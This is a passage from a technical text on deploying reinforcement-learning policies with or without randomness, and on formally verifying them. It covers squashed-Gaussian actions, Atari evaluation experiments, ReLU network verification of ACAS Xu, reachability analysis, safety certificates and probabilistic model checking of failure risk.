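The bound on the gap allows this. Choosing −10 or 10 degrees with equal probability counts as white noise with σ = 10. If the reward rises steadily from 0 at straight ahead to 1 at 5 degrees, L is 0.2 for this one decision, so the bound allows a loss of up to 2, and the actual loss is 1.

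A policy with a single Gaussian is less likely to have a mean action that hits the obstacle. If it were centred on the obstacle with σ = 10, it would miss about 62% of the time, but moving the mean slightly to either side would make it miss more often, so training tends to push the mean off centre. A two-peaked policy already avoids the obstacle when it samples actions, so training doesn't push its overall mean away in the same way. Engineers who use mixtures of Gaussians should therefore deploy the centre of one peak instead of the overall mean.

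With the randomness off, a softmax policy over "left", "straight" and "right" takes the most probable action rather than an average of the three. If left and right are almost equally probable, a small change in the sensor readings can reverse their order from one step to the next, making the car weave towards the obstacle. Sampling a new action at every step can cause the same problem. In both cases, the fix is to give the policy some memory of the side it has already chosen.

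### Squashed actions

SAC usually keeps its actions within limits by squashing them. It draws u from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then outputs y = tanh(u), which always lies between −1 and 1. The standard way to switch off the draw is to output tanh(μ). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces*, point out that this is generally not the likeliest action. The density of y is

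p(y) = 1/(1 − y²) × N(artanh y; μ, σ²)

where N is the Gaussian density and artanh reverses the squashing. The first factor grows near the limits, where tanh crowds a wide range of u into a narrow band of y.

For a tanh-squashed Gaussian with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the squashed mean is 0.76, where the density is 1.9. The density peaks at 2.7, at an action of 0.90, and the average action is about 0.69. "Switching off the noise" could mean using any of these three actions, which are noticeably different commands for a motor.

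Chen and colleagues tested the difference on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid with 61 action components. Standard SAC used tanh(μ) as its action, while a corrected version searched a grid of 5,000 values for the most likely action. Over five seeds, the corrected version earned more reward on all four tasks: lifting a weight, turning cubes in the hands, and two versions of arranging objects on shelves.

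The most likely action is still not the right choice in general. Because tanh preserves order, tanh(μ) is the median of the distribution, and there is no general mathematical reason for a peak to earn more reward than the median. The peak can also be an extreme action. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, the density dips at 0 and peaks at about ±0.96, so the most likely steering command would turn the wheel almost fully to one side, while tanh(μ) would steer straight ahead. The experiments also compare two noise-free versions, so they don't show whether either does better than the policy with its noise on.

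### Eleven ways of choosing an action in Atari games

In the corridor example, a deterministic memoryless policy can loop forever where a coin flip would escape. To see how often turning off the randomness hurts in practice, Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, trained 40 PPO agents, five for each of eight Atari games, for 10 million steps each. They then ran each agent for 100 episodes under each of eleven rules for choosing actions.

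One rule took the most probable action, and five sampled from the softmax at temperatures from 0.1 to 10, where temperature 1 is the policy as trained. Another shifted the network's scores so that the lowest was zero, then sampled actions in proportion to them, which gives a much flatter distribution. The remaining four dropped the one or two lowest-scored actions before sampling. Two of these used the softmax at temperature 1, and two used the flatter distribution. The table gives mean scores for four of the rules.

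| Game | Most probable action | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 984 | 1,106 | 1,056 |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Breakout | 154 | 198 | 242 | 205 |
| Enduro | 775 | 787 | 780 | 678 |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| KungFuMaster | 22,803 | 31,318 | 19,290 | 13,740 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Qbert | 3,894 | 3,778 | 3,440 | 2,405 |

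Jang and colleagues report that deterministic play was best in three games and that some randomness was better in five. This comparison favours randomness because it compares one deterministic rule with the best of ten alternatives, and in Enduro and Freeway randomness led by only a few per cent. The deterministic version scored higher than the policy as trained in five games and lower in three. Breakout is the clearest case against deterministic play, which temperature 0.5 outscored by 57%.

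Turning the randomness off did not always make the scores steadier. In Pong, every deterministic episode ended with the maximum score of 21. In Breakout, however, the standard deviation of the scores was 96% of the mean for deterministic play and 59% at temperature 0.5. A safety team would also care about the worst episodes, which can rank the rules differently from the averages. In KungFuMaster, deterministic play had a higher mean than temperature 0.5, but its worst episode scored 3,400, compared with 8,000 at temperature 0.5.

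The researchers hypothesize that the deterministic agents in games such as Breakout get stuck in repetitive patterns, or that different situations look the same on screen. Either explanation would be consistent with the corridor example.

Jang and colleagues' explanation for the opposite result, in which randomness lowers the score, is less convincing. When an agent took an action its policy rated very unlikely, the outcome was usually worse than its value network predicted. In KungFuMaster at temperature 2, the average shortfall for the least likely actions was 10.7. They conclude that the value network has overfitted to common actions and that its errors cause the poor scores. But a PPO agent does not use its value network to choose actions. The network also estimates the average return over the policy's own actions, so the return after a worse-than-average action should fall short of even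 a perfect estimate. A simpler explanation is that unlikely actions are often bad, and higher temperatures make the agent take more of them.

Dropping the lowest-scored actions made little difference at temperature 1, where the agents rarely took them. With the flatter distribution, dropping two actions in Qbert raised the mean score from 372 to 1,201, still far below the score for deterministic play. Removing a few bad actions therefore isn't enough to fix a policy that spreads its probability too evenly over the rest.

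### Testing the version that will run

Jang and colleagues recommend tuning the amount of randomness at evaluation, starting from the most probable action or a low temperature. A system that can do harm needs a more thorough procedure for choosing that amount.

1. Specify the noise-free version exactly. For a squashed Gaussian, say whether it outputs the squashed mean or the likeliest action. For a mixture, say which peak it uses.
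2. Run the stochastic and deterministic versions from the same starting states, and compare their worst runs as well as their average returns. On a small task a model checker can calculate the risk of each version, a method that the section on proving properties of a stochastic policy applies to the game Crazy Climber.
3. Measure every constrained cost again. A policy that met its budget only because it drew actions at random may exceed it without the draw, even as its reward goes up.
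4. Find the states where σ is large or the two most probable actions are nearly tied, and test those separately. The two versions differ most there.
5. Look for repeated sequences of observations and actions in the logs, and give the agent a time limit with a safe way to stop.
6. If the team tries several temperatures or rules, choose between them on one set of seeds and confirm the result on another. The best of eleven scores is partly luck.

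If the deterministic version fails, the team can keep a low temperature if the remaining random actions are acceptable. It can also add memory, or continue training while gradually reducing the noise σ, so that the agent learns under nearly the conditions it will meet in use. The guarantees on sample numbers do not cover a changing σ, so the resulting policy still needs testing.

The deterministic version should be treated as a new system for approval. It visits different states and may rely more on its safety filter, and incident rates measured with the noise on do not apply to it. The test report and the record of use should both state which version ran, because the same trained weights can produce either one.

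## Proving properties of a deterministic policy

A deterministic policy is a fixed function, so an engineer can try to prove properties that hold for every input in a region, including inputs nobody tests. Such a proof can show that the policy never takes a certain action in that region, which cannot be shown for a plain softmax policy. How useful the proof is depends on the region, the action, and what happens after the policy acts.

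### What a proof claims

The engineer chooses a region X of inputs and a set U of unsafe actions, and tries to show that

μ(s) ∉ U for every s in X

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use the example of a robot that measures distances with a laser and can go forward, left or right. A network scores each move, and the robot takes the one with the highest score. When an obstacle is straight ahead, X contains the readings the laser should return, plus every reading within its margin of error. The robot never goes forward if

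max(y_left, y_right) > y_forward for every reading in X

This claim applies only to readings in X, and it doesn't establish whether the robot will hit a second obstacle when it turns left. If an engineer underestimates the laser's error, the robot can still drive into the wall even though the claim has been proved.

Verifiers are programs that search for such proofs. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can report that a dangerous policy is safe, while an incomplete one may only waste an engineer's time.

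### Searching for a counterexample

One method uses a solver to search X for an input that leads to an unsafe action. Any such input gives the engineer a concrete failure to study. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds.

Most networks that engineers verify consist of ReLU neurons. Each computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once the solver fixes which neurons are on, the network is linear and the property is easy to check. Verification is hard because n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of on and off.

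Suppose a controller brakes a cart harder the further it is from a centre line. The input x is the distance from the line in metres, between −1 and 1, with negative values on the left. Two neurons produce the braking force

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

and the wheels lock at a force of 1.5 or more. There are four combinations to check. With only the first neuron on, y = x, which is at most 1. With only the second on, y = −x, which is also at most 1. With both on or both off, x has to be 0, and so does y. No combination reaches 1.5, so the wheels never lock.

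A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that skips most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by temporarily allowing a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input. The solver repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron into separate on and off cases only after repairing it five times. In the experiments, splitting about 10% of the neurons often made it unnecessary to split the rest.

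Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, by building logical formulas out of neurons. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, which makes it a logical "or". A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on a family of logic puzzles for which nobody knows a fast method. Trained networks are often easier than this worst case, but an engineer cannot know in advance how long a proof will take.

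### Bounding the outputs

The other method computes a range that is sure to contain every output the network can produce from X. For the cart, it goes through the network layer by layer:

1. The first neuron receives x, which lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1.
2. The second neuron receives −x, which has the same range, so its output also lies between 0 and 1.
3. The braking force is the sum of the two outputs, so it lies between 0 and 2.

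The true range of the force is 0 to 1. The calculated range of 0 to 2 is too wide because the calculation treats the neurons as independent, and a force of 2 would require the cart to be a metre to the right and a metre to the left at once. Since the calculated range includes forces above 1.5, the engineer can't yet tell whether the policy can produce them.

Splitting the region helps. If x lies between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and the force lies between 0 and 1. The same argument works on the other side, so the two halves together prove the property. This method is called branch-and-bound, and verifiers that use it keep splitting the regions that remain undecided.

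Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. When z lies between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel because the lines preserve both neurons' dependence on the same input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading verifier that combines such linear bounds with branch-and-bound and can process tens of thousands of subregions at once on a graphics processor.

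Write R for the computed set of outputs, which contains all the true ones and usually some others. There are three possible results:

- If R and U do not overlap, the policy is safe throughout X.
- If R lies entirely inside U, every input in X leads to an unsafe action.
- If R lies partly inside U, the bound settles nothing, and the verifier has to split the region or look for a counterexample.

By the definition in Marzari and colleagues' survey, however, there is a violation if and only if R lies entirely inside U. Containment does imply a violation, but a policy can also violate the property when R only partly overlaps U. Suppose the cart's wheels lock at 0.9 instead of 1.5. At x = 1 the force is 1, so the wheels lock. But the range from 0 to 2 is not contained in U, so under the definition, read literally, there is no violation. To prove safety, an engineer has to check that R and U do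 not overlap.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues developed their solver for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers had computed a policy in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds as inputs and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

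Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations covers all the inputs between the ones tried. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
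| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | proved for all 42 networks tried |
| Intruder near and coming from the left: "strong right" | proved for the 1 network tried |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | no answer for the 1 network tried |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | counterexample for the 1 network tried |

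The 35 networks with counterexamples turned out to be acceptable. They are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The property was wrong because it did not describe what the engineers wanted. The counterexample in the last row was a real error, an input where the network's output did not match the table, and the team planned to fix it by retraining.

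The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing in total. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the contest now allows 116 seconds to check each of 186 pairings of an ACAS Xu network with a property.

### What current tools can prove

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues divide the field by how many steps a proof covers. Single-step methods check whether the policy can choose an unsafe action now, but not what happens afterwards. They are the most mature, and an engineer can apply them without a model of the environment. Multi-step methods check whether the policy and environment together can ever reach an unsafe state. These methods require much more computation, and Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for comparing them.

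In the survey's single-step comparison, many tools performed about equally well on an ACAS Xu property. On policies for other control tasks, tools based on bounds were faster than exact solvers, and the difference in speed grew with the number of properties. The best tools in the 2025 competition have likewise converged on linear bounds, branch-and-bound and graphics processors.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Three of the seven tools that finished gave answers that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample. Of these 62 answers, 55 came from one tool that relies on sampling and has no soundness guarantee. Every network in one benchmark has a hidden counterexample, so a verifier that reports any of them as safe must have a bug.

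An engineer may also want to know where a policy fails, so as to retrain it there or have a backup take over. Mapping the whole region of inputs that lead to a given output is harder than finding a single failure. The exact problem is #P-hard, the counting counterpart of NP-hard. The survey compares methods on VCAS, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes as an open-source prototype for vertical collision avoidance:

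| Method | Share of the region found | Wrongly included | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |

The figures come from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025), which set a target of 90%. The last two methods offer only probabilistic guarantees. The survey calls the mapped regions unsafe, but on VCAS the region is just where one of nine pieces of advice scores highest.

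If such a region were unsafe, the fast methods would leave almost a tenth of it off the map. Such a map is good enough for choosing where to collect more training data, but treating everything outside it as safe would be a serious error. The missing part could contain the states that the aircraft visits most, because the percentages measure volume, not how often a state occurs. For a proof of safety, the map has to include every unsafe input, even if it also includes some safe ones.

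### When every step looks right and the aircraft still collide

The ACAS Xu proofs concern one piece of advice at a time. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out that nobody had proved that aircraft following the networks' advice could not collide. Bak and Tran (2022) attempted such a proof in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, but found collisions.

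Their assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed the advice immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. A near-collision meant coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation left. The search ran backwards from these states:

1. Divide all the near-collision states into small cells.
2. For each cell, compute the states that could have led to it one second earlier.
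3. Round those states to a grid, run the network on each grid point, and keep the ones where it gives the advice that leads to the cell.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which makes the cell safe, or until the aircraft are so far apart that the system would not yet have been active, which means a whole encounter ends in a near-collision.

Rounding changes the system slightly, so Bak and Tran replayed each encounter with the original networks and refined the grid if the near-collision disappeared. They usually found a confirmed case in under a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

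Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, Bak and Tran found about 17 near-collisions per batch at equal altitude, and one in every 14 batches or so when the vertical separation was changing. None involved speeds as extreme as some of those the backward search turned up. (They drew the starting states uniformly, so these numbers do not estimate the risk in real traffic.)

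The method also produced a proof that no near-collision is possible if the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. But the proof applies to the version that rounds its inputs, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the product. The original networks could fail at 964 feet per second.

### Following a set of states through time

Forward methods start from a set of initial states. Let f be the model of the environment, so that the closed loop moves from x to g(x) = f(x, μ(x)). The verifier computes a set R₁ that contains every state reachable in one step, then a set R₂ that contains every state reachable from R₁ in one more step, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

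The error can grow quickly. Suppose the closed loop turns a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step. A square of starting states centred there keeps its size and returns to its original position after eight steps. A verifier that stores each set as an upright box has to enclose the tilted square in a new box √2 times as wide. The same enlargement happens at every step, so after eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as the true set. Most of the states in it are unreachable, but the verifier can't distinguish them from the reachable ones, so any unsafe state among them blocks the proof.

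The verifier can avoid this by treating several steps as one function. Eight turns of 45 degrees make a full circle, so a single calculation over all eight gives the exact answer. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls the step-by-step approach concrete and the combined one symbolic. But the combined function contains a copy of the network for every step. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the exact description grows with the total number of neurons, across all the steps, that could be either on or off. It therefore sets a limit and replaces the remaining neurons with straight-line bounds like those for the cart, which brings back some of the error.

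These proofs require a model of the environment. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) includes disturbances in its model, so the sets must cover every disturbance the designer allows. If the real wind is stronger than the model allows, the proof no longer applies. Sometimes the model is itself a neural network, as in one benchmark in the 2025 competition, which replaces the physics of a small drone with a network trained to imitate it. This suits the verification tools, but an engineer still has to bound the difference between the network's behavior and the drone's.

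### Certificates for unlimited time

Another kind of proof uses a function of the state instead of following the states themselves. If the engineer finds a function that behaves in a certain way at every step, the conclusion holds for any number of steps.

A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a target state x*. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step:

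V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*

Suppose a steering policy halves a cart's distance from the centre line at each step, so g(x) = 0.5x. With V(x) = x², each step cuts V to a quarter of its value, and the cart settles on the line. If the engineer has checked that V decreases only for states in a limited region, the proof must also show that the cart stays in that region. Engineers usually ensure this by starting the cart where V is below some level c, chosen so that all such states lie inside the checked region. Since V only falls, it stays below c and the cart stays in the region.

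A barrier function B proves that the system never reaches an unsafe state. B must be positive at every unsafe state and at most zero at every starting state, and every step from a state where B is at most zero must lead to another such state. Suppose the cart has walls 2 metres to either side and a gust can push it up to w metres at each step. One candidate is B(x) = |x| − c. From a state with |x| ≤ c, the next distance is at most 0.5c + w, which is at most c if c ≥ 2w. For gusts of up to 0.4 metres, c = 1 therefore works, and a cart that starts within a metre of the line always stays within a metre of it.

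With gusts of 0.6 metres, c = 1 fails but c = 1.2 works. A failed certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because another function might succeed. Once gusts reach a metre, this kind of barrier can't prove that the cart stays off the walls, and steady gusts in one direction would push it to a wall. The barrier is more useful for safety than the Lyapunov proof, which fails with any gust because the cart never quite settles.

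Few real systems have certificates this simple, so engineers often train a second neural network to serve as V or B, which they must then verify too. Li and colleagues combine the policy, the environment model and the certificate into one function and apply the same bounds as before. They allow a small tolerance around the target, where V cannot fall any further. The check has to cover the whole region of operation instead of a small neighbourhood of one input, which limits how large a system it can handle. The competition's benchmark for safety certificates has nine control tasks, none with more than six state variables.

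### Where the chosen action jumps

A policy that takes the highest-scoring action must have boundaries in its input space where two scores are equal, unless it always takes the same action. At a boundary, the smallest change in the input can switch the action. If "left" scores 0.02 higher than "right", the policy always goes left, but a slight change in the sensor reading that puts "right" ahead by 0.02 makes it always go right. Under a softmax at temperature 1, the same change lowers the probability of "left" from 50.5% to 49.5%.

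Katz and colleagues measured how close five input points of an ACAS Xu network were to the boundaries where its advice changes. At three points, no change of up to 0.1 in the inputs altered the advice. At the other two, a change of up to 0.05 could alter it, but no change of up to 0.025 could. An engineer can therefore prove that the advice is stable around a given point, but not around every point, because some points lie on a boundary.

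A softmax policy's probabilities change smoothly, but each draw is still either "left" or "right", so the agent can weave when the two are almost equally likely unless it favours its previous choice, as the ACAS Xu networks do. A policy that outputs a steering angle directly from a standard network has no boundaries where its action jumps, although the angle may still change steeply.

Some jumps come from the inputs. In one of Bak and Tran's near-collisions, the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the end, as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but their numerical values are at opposite ends of the scale. Bak and Tran consider this a likely cause of the near-collision. A softmax would not have helped, because its probabilities would have jumped with the input. Giving the network the sine and cosine of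 the angle would remove the jump.

Near a boundary, rounding errors can also decide the action. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0 or 1 depending on the order of the operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers prove facts about an ideal network that uses exact arithmetic, while the deployed network only approximates it. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and these misled every verifier they tested. An attacker would need to be able to tamper with the network and know something about the hardware it will run on. For a network that hasn't been tampered with, the practical lesson is to prove that the safe action outscores the others by more than the largest possible rounding error. Szász and colleagues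 also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, where that error has a known limit.

### Safe without being predictable

A proof of safety doesn't make a system easy to forecast, even when the model is exact and nothing is random. Suppose the state x of a closed loop starts between 0 and 1 and moves to 4x(1 − x) at each step. A one-line proof shows that the state stays in that range forever, because 4x(1 − x) is between 0 and 1 whenever x is. But a small error in the starting state roughly doubles at each step, so an observer who knows the start to one part in a million can't usefully predict the state after about 20 steps.

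The proof is enough if the designer only needs the state to stay between 0 and 1, but people who have to plan around the system need more, such as a narrower range or frequent updates on the current state. Computing tighter bounds would not help them, because the reachable states here really do spread out.

### Policies with memory or attention

Memory makes proofs harder because the action then depends on the past as well as on the current input. For example, the corridor agent with one bit of memory heads west until it has seen the west end. A verifier that allows every combination of position and memory would include the case where the agent has just left the west end but doesn't remember it. The agent would then turn back and loop forever, so the verifier would report a failure that can't happen.

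With one bit of memory, an engineer can rule out the impossible combination by hand. A recurrent network may have hundreds of continuous memory values, and Marzari and colleagues explain that standard bounds cannot exclude the values that no real history could produce. The verifier then raises false alarms or fails to reach an answer.

Language models are hard to verify. They read their history through attention, which multiplies values computed from the input and applies a softmax inside the network. Neither operation is piecewise linear like a ReLU, and the input length varies. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers, image classifiers that use attention, has two models with two or three layers and roughly 70,000 parameters each, and its designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Large language models have billions of parameters. Their unsafe set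 is also hard to define, since no inequality on token scores captures "harmful advice".

Another of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, shows what is feasible for text. Part of it concerns questions about whether a chatbot is human, which the chatbot may be legally required to answer truthfully. A language model turns each question and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, which are treated as points. The verifier then tries to prove that a small classifier recognises every point in the smallest box around them as this kind of question. The proof doesn't cover new paraphrases that fall outside the box, or the chatbot's reply, even at temperature zero.

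## Proving properties of a stochastic policy

With a deterministic policy, an engineer can ask whether a failure is possible at all. Failure is possible under most stochastic policies, so it is more useful to ask how probable it is within a given number of steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, recommends stating the safety of stochastic agents this way. One of its examples is a probability below 0.01 that an agent reads data without authenticating first.

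The usual formal language for such statements is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For example,

P<0.01 [F≤100 collision]

means that the probability of a collision within 100 steps is below 1%. F stands for "eventually", and without the 100 the statement has no time limit.

An agent that never moves may satisfy this formula. A reach-avoid specification, as *VeRecycle* (2025) describes it, also requires the agent to reach a target. It defines the starting, target and unsafe states, and sets a minimum probability of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one.

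### When every action is possible

A guarantee that something never happens has to cover every action the policy might draw. A plain softmax or Gaussian policy can draw any action, so a proof that such an agent never reaches an unsafe state would depend only on the environment and would hold for any policy. A Gaussian steering policy therefore has no worst-case guarantee unless every steering angle is harmless.

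Designers can limit the range of actions by clipping a Gaussian policy's samples or by using a Beta distribution, which has a finite range, as in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (2021). SAC's tanh squashing also bounds the action, though *Beyond Distributions* (2025) lists drawbacks such as gradients that vanish near the limits. A fixed range is often not enough for safety, because a steering angle that is harmless on an open road may be dangerous beside a wall.

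Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, let the permitted set A(s) change with the state. They cut off the part of the distribution outside it and rescale the rest:

π_A(a|s) = π(a|s)/Z if a is in A(s), and 0 otherwise

Z is the probability that the original policy assigns to the permitted set. In the earlier steering example, with a safe range of −10 to 10 degrees, a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, Z is about 0.16. Truncated draws average about 9 degrees, while a projection filter outputs exactly 10 degrees 84% of the time. Neither method exceeds 10 degrees, but projection keeps the agent at the limit, where a small error in the calculated safe range matters most.

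Drawing from a truncated distribution can be slow. The simplest method, rejection sampling, draws from the original policy until it gets a permitted action. In this example it needs about six attempts on average, but if the mean were 40 degrees, it would practically never finish, which is unacceptable in a controller with a deadline. After a fixed number of failures, Stolz and colleagues switch to a random walk inside the permitted set, which takes a predictable amount of time if the set is not too elongated.

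A projection filter and a truncated policy support the same worst-case guarantee under the same conditions. Every permitted action must leave the agent with some safe way to continue, disturbances must stay within the range the designer assumed, the software must deliver an action in time, and nothing may alter the action afterwards. The proof then depends on the permitted set, not the policy's network, so it still holds if the team retrains the network.

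### Calculating the probability of failure

Without such a limit on actions, an engineer can still calculate how likely a failure is. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Gross and Spieker do this in four steps:

1. Start from the initial state, ask the policy for its action probabilities, and add every state that an action with positive probability can lead to.
2. Repeat this for each new state until no more appear.
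3. Weight the transitions by the action probabilities, as in the earlier example where 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, to get the induced Markov chain.
4. Pass the chain and a PCTL property to Storm, a program called a probabilistic model checker, which computes the probability that the property holds.

For a time limit of k steps, the calculation works backwards. Let x_k(s) be the probability of failure within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For every other state x₀(s) is 0, and

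x_k(s) = Σ P(s′|s) x_{k−1}(s′), summed over the next states s′

Suppose a robot on a platform moves from the open floor to the edge with probability 0.1 at each step. At the edge it falls with probability 0.05 and otherwise returns to the open floor. From the open floor, the probability of a fall within two steps is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Within three steps it is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0095. Unlike a set of simulated runs, the calculation includes every possible path, however unlikely.

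The method needs a model of the environment and a memoryless policy. It only queries the policy, so the size of the network doesn't matter. Its result also applies to any other network that induces the same chain, because, as *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) points out, an observer could not tell the two policies apart.

Gross and Spieker trained PPO policies for simplified versions of two Atari games and for Avoidance, the grid with two moving obstacles. They checked each policy both as trained and in a version that always takes the most likely action.

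| Task and event | Version | Probability | States | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | likeliest action | 0.7 | 123 | 2.5 |
| | as trained | 0.7 | 496 | 11 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | likeliest action | 0.0 | 8,192 | 146 |
| | as trained | 1.0 | 40,960 | 1,313 |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | likeliest action | 0.84 | 625 | 1.5 |
| | as trained | 0.84 | 15,625 | 1,325 |

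In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. The agent never collides if it always takes the likeliest action, but it is certain to collide eventually if it samples actions from its trained policy. An earlier tool, COOL-MC, checked stochastic policies by following only their likeliest actions, so it would have reported no risk for this one. Unlike in Avoidance, deploying the policy deterministically removes the risk here, at least in the model.

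The trained policies reached 496, 40,960 and 15,625 states, the most that any policy could reach in each task, as one would expect from a softmax. Building only the reachable part of the model therefore makes it much smaller for a deterministic policy, but no smaller for a plain softmax. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) relies on this reduction for a deterministic policy. Most of the time goes into building the chain. Storm needed only 0.4 seconds for the whole Crazy Climber model when it had no policy to query.

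Checking the environment without a policy also shows the best and worst results that any policy could achieve. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the highest achievable probability of success is 1.0, so the trained policy's 0.7 is due to its training rather than the traffic. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) judges policies against the best achievable probability. For Avoidance, that would be the lowest possible collision probability. Gross and Spieker give only the highest, 1.0, so it is unclear how much a better policy could have reduced the collision probability of 0.84.

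### How a small risk becomes a certainty

A probability of 1.0 with no time limit doesn't mean that a collision will happen soon. For the robot on the platform, the probability of a fall from the open floor depends on the time limit as follows.

| Time limit | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 4% |
| 100 steps | 36% |
| 1,000 steps | 99% |
| none | 100% |

The first fall comes after 220 steps on average. If the robot fell from the edge with probability 0.00005 instead of 0.05, the average would be about 220,000 steps, but the last row of the table would still be 100%.

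Risk compounds even when steps are not independent, provided that, wherever the agent is, the probability of a failure in the next m steps is at least some fixed ε above zero. The probability of surviving n such periods is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. A finite chain meets this condition whenever every reachable state has a path to a failure. A plain softmax policy can follow any path that the environment allows, so with no time limit, a policy that collides every minute and one that collides once a century can both have a collision probability of 1.0. For Crazy Climber, an engineer would also want the average time to the first collision, or the probability of a collision within one session of play.

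Failure is not certain if the run can end first or the agent can reach a state from which it cannot fail. A Freeway run ends when the chicken gets across, which is why the policy can score 0.7 without a time limit. Failure may also be avoidable if the risk shrinks fast enough. If the risk is 1% at the first step and halves at each later step, the total never exceeds 2%.

Gaussian disturbances cause the same problem in continuous systems. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) gives an example of a system that has at least a 30% chance of leaving the safe set at every step, even under the best control. The paper therefore bounds the probability of leaving within K steps. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) also favours a finite horizon.

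The number of steps in a guarantee has to cover a useful length of real time. If a controller acts ten times a second, a guarantee for 100 steps covers ten seconds. A team can extend it if the same bound p on the risk holds from every state in which a safe ten-second period can end. The risk over n periods is then at most np, so to keep the risk over an hour (360 periods) below 1%, p has to be about 0.003% or less.

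### Continuous states and interval MDPs

A cart or a car has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, so nobody can build its chain one state at a time. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) group states into regions instead. For each region and action, they compute the lowest and highest probability the policy gives that action anywhere in the region.

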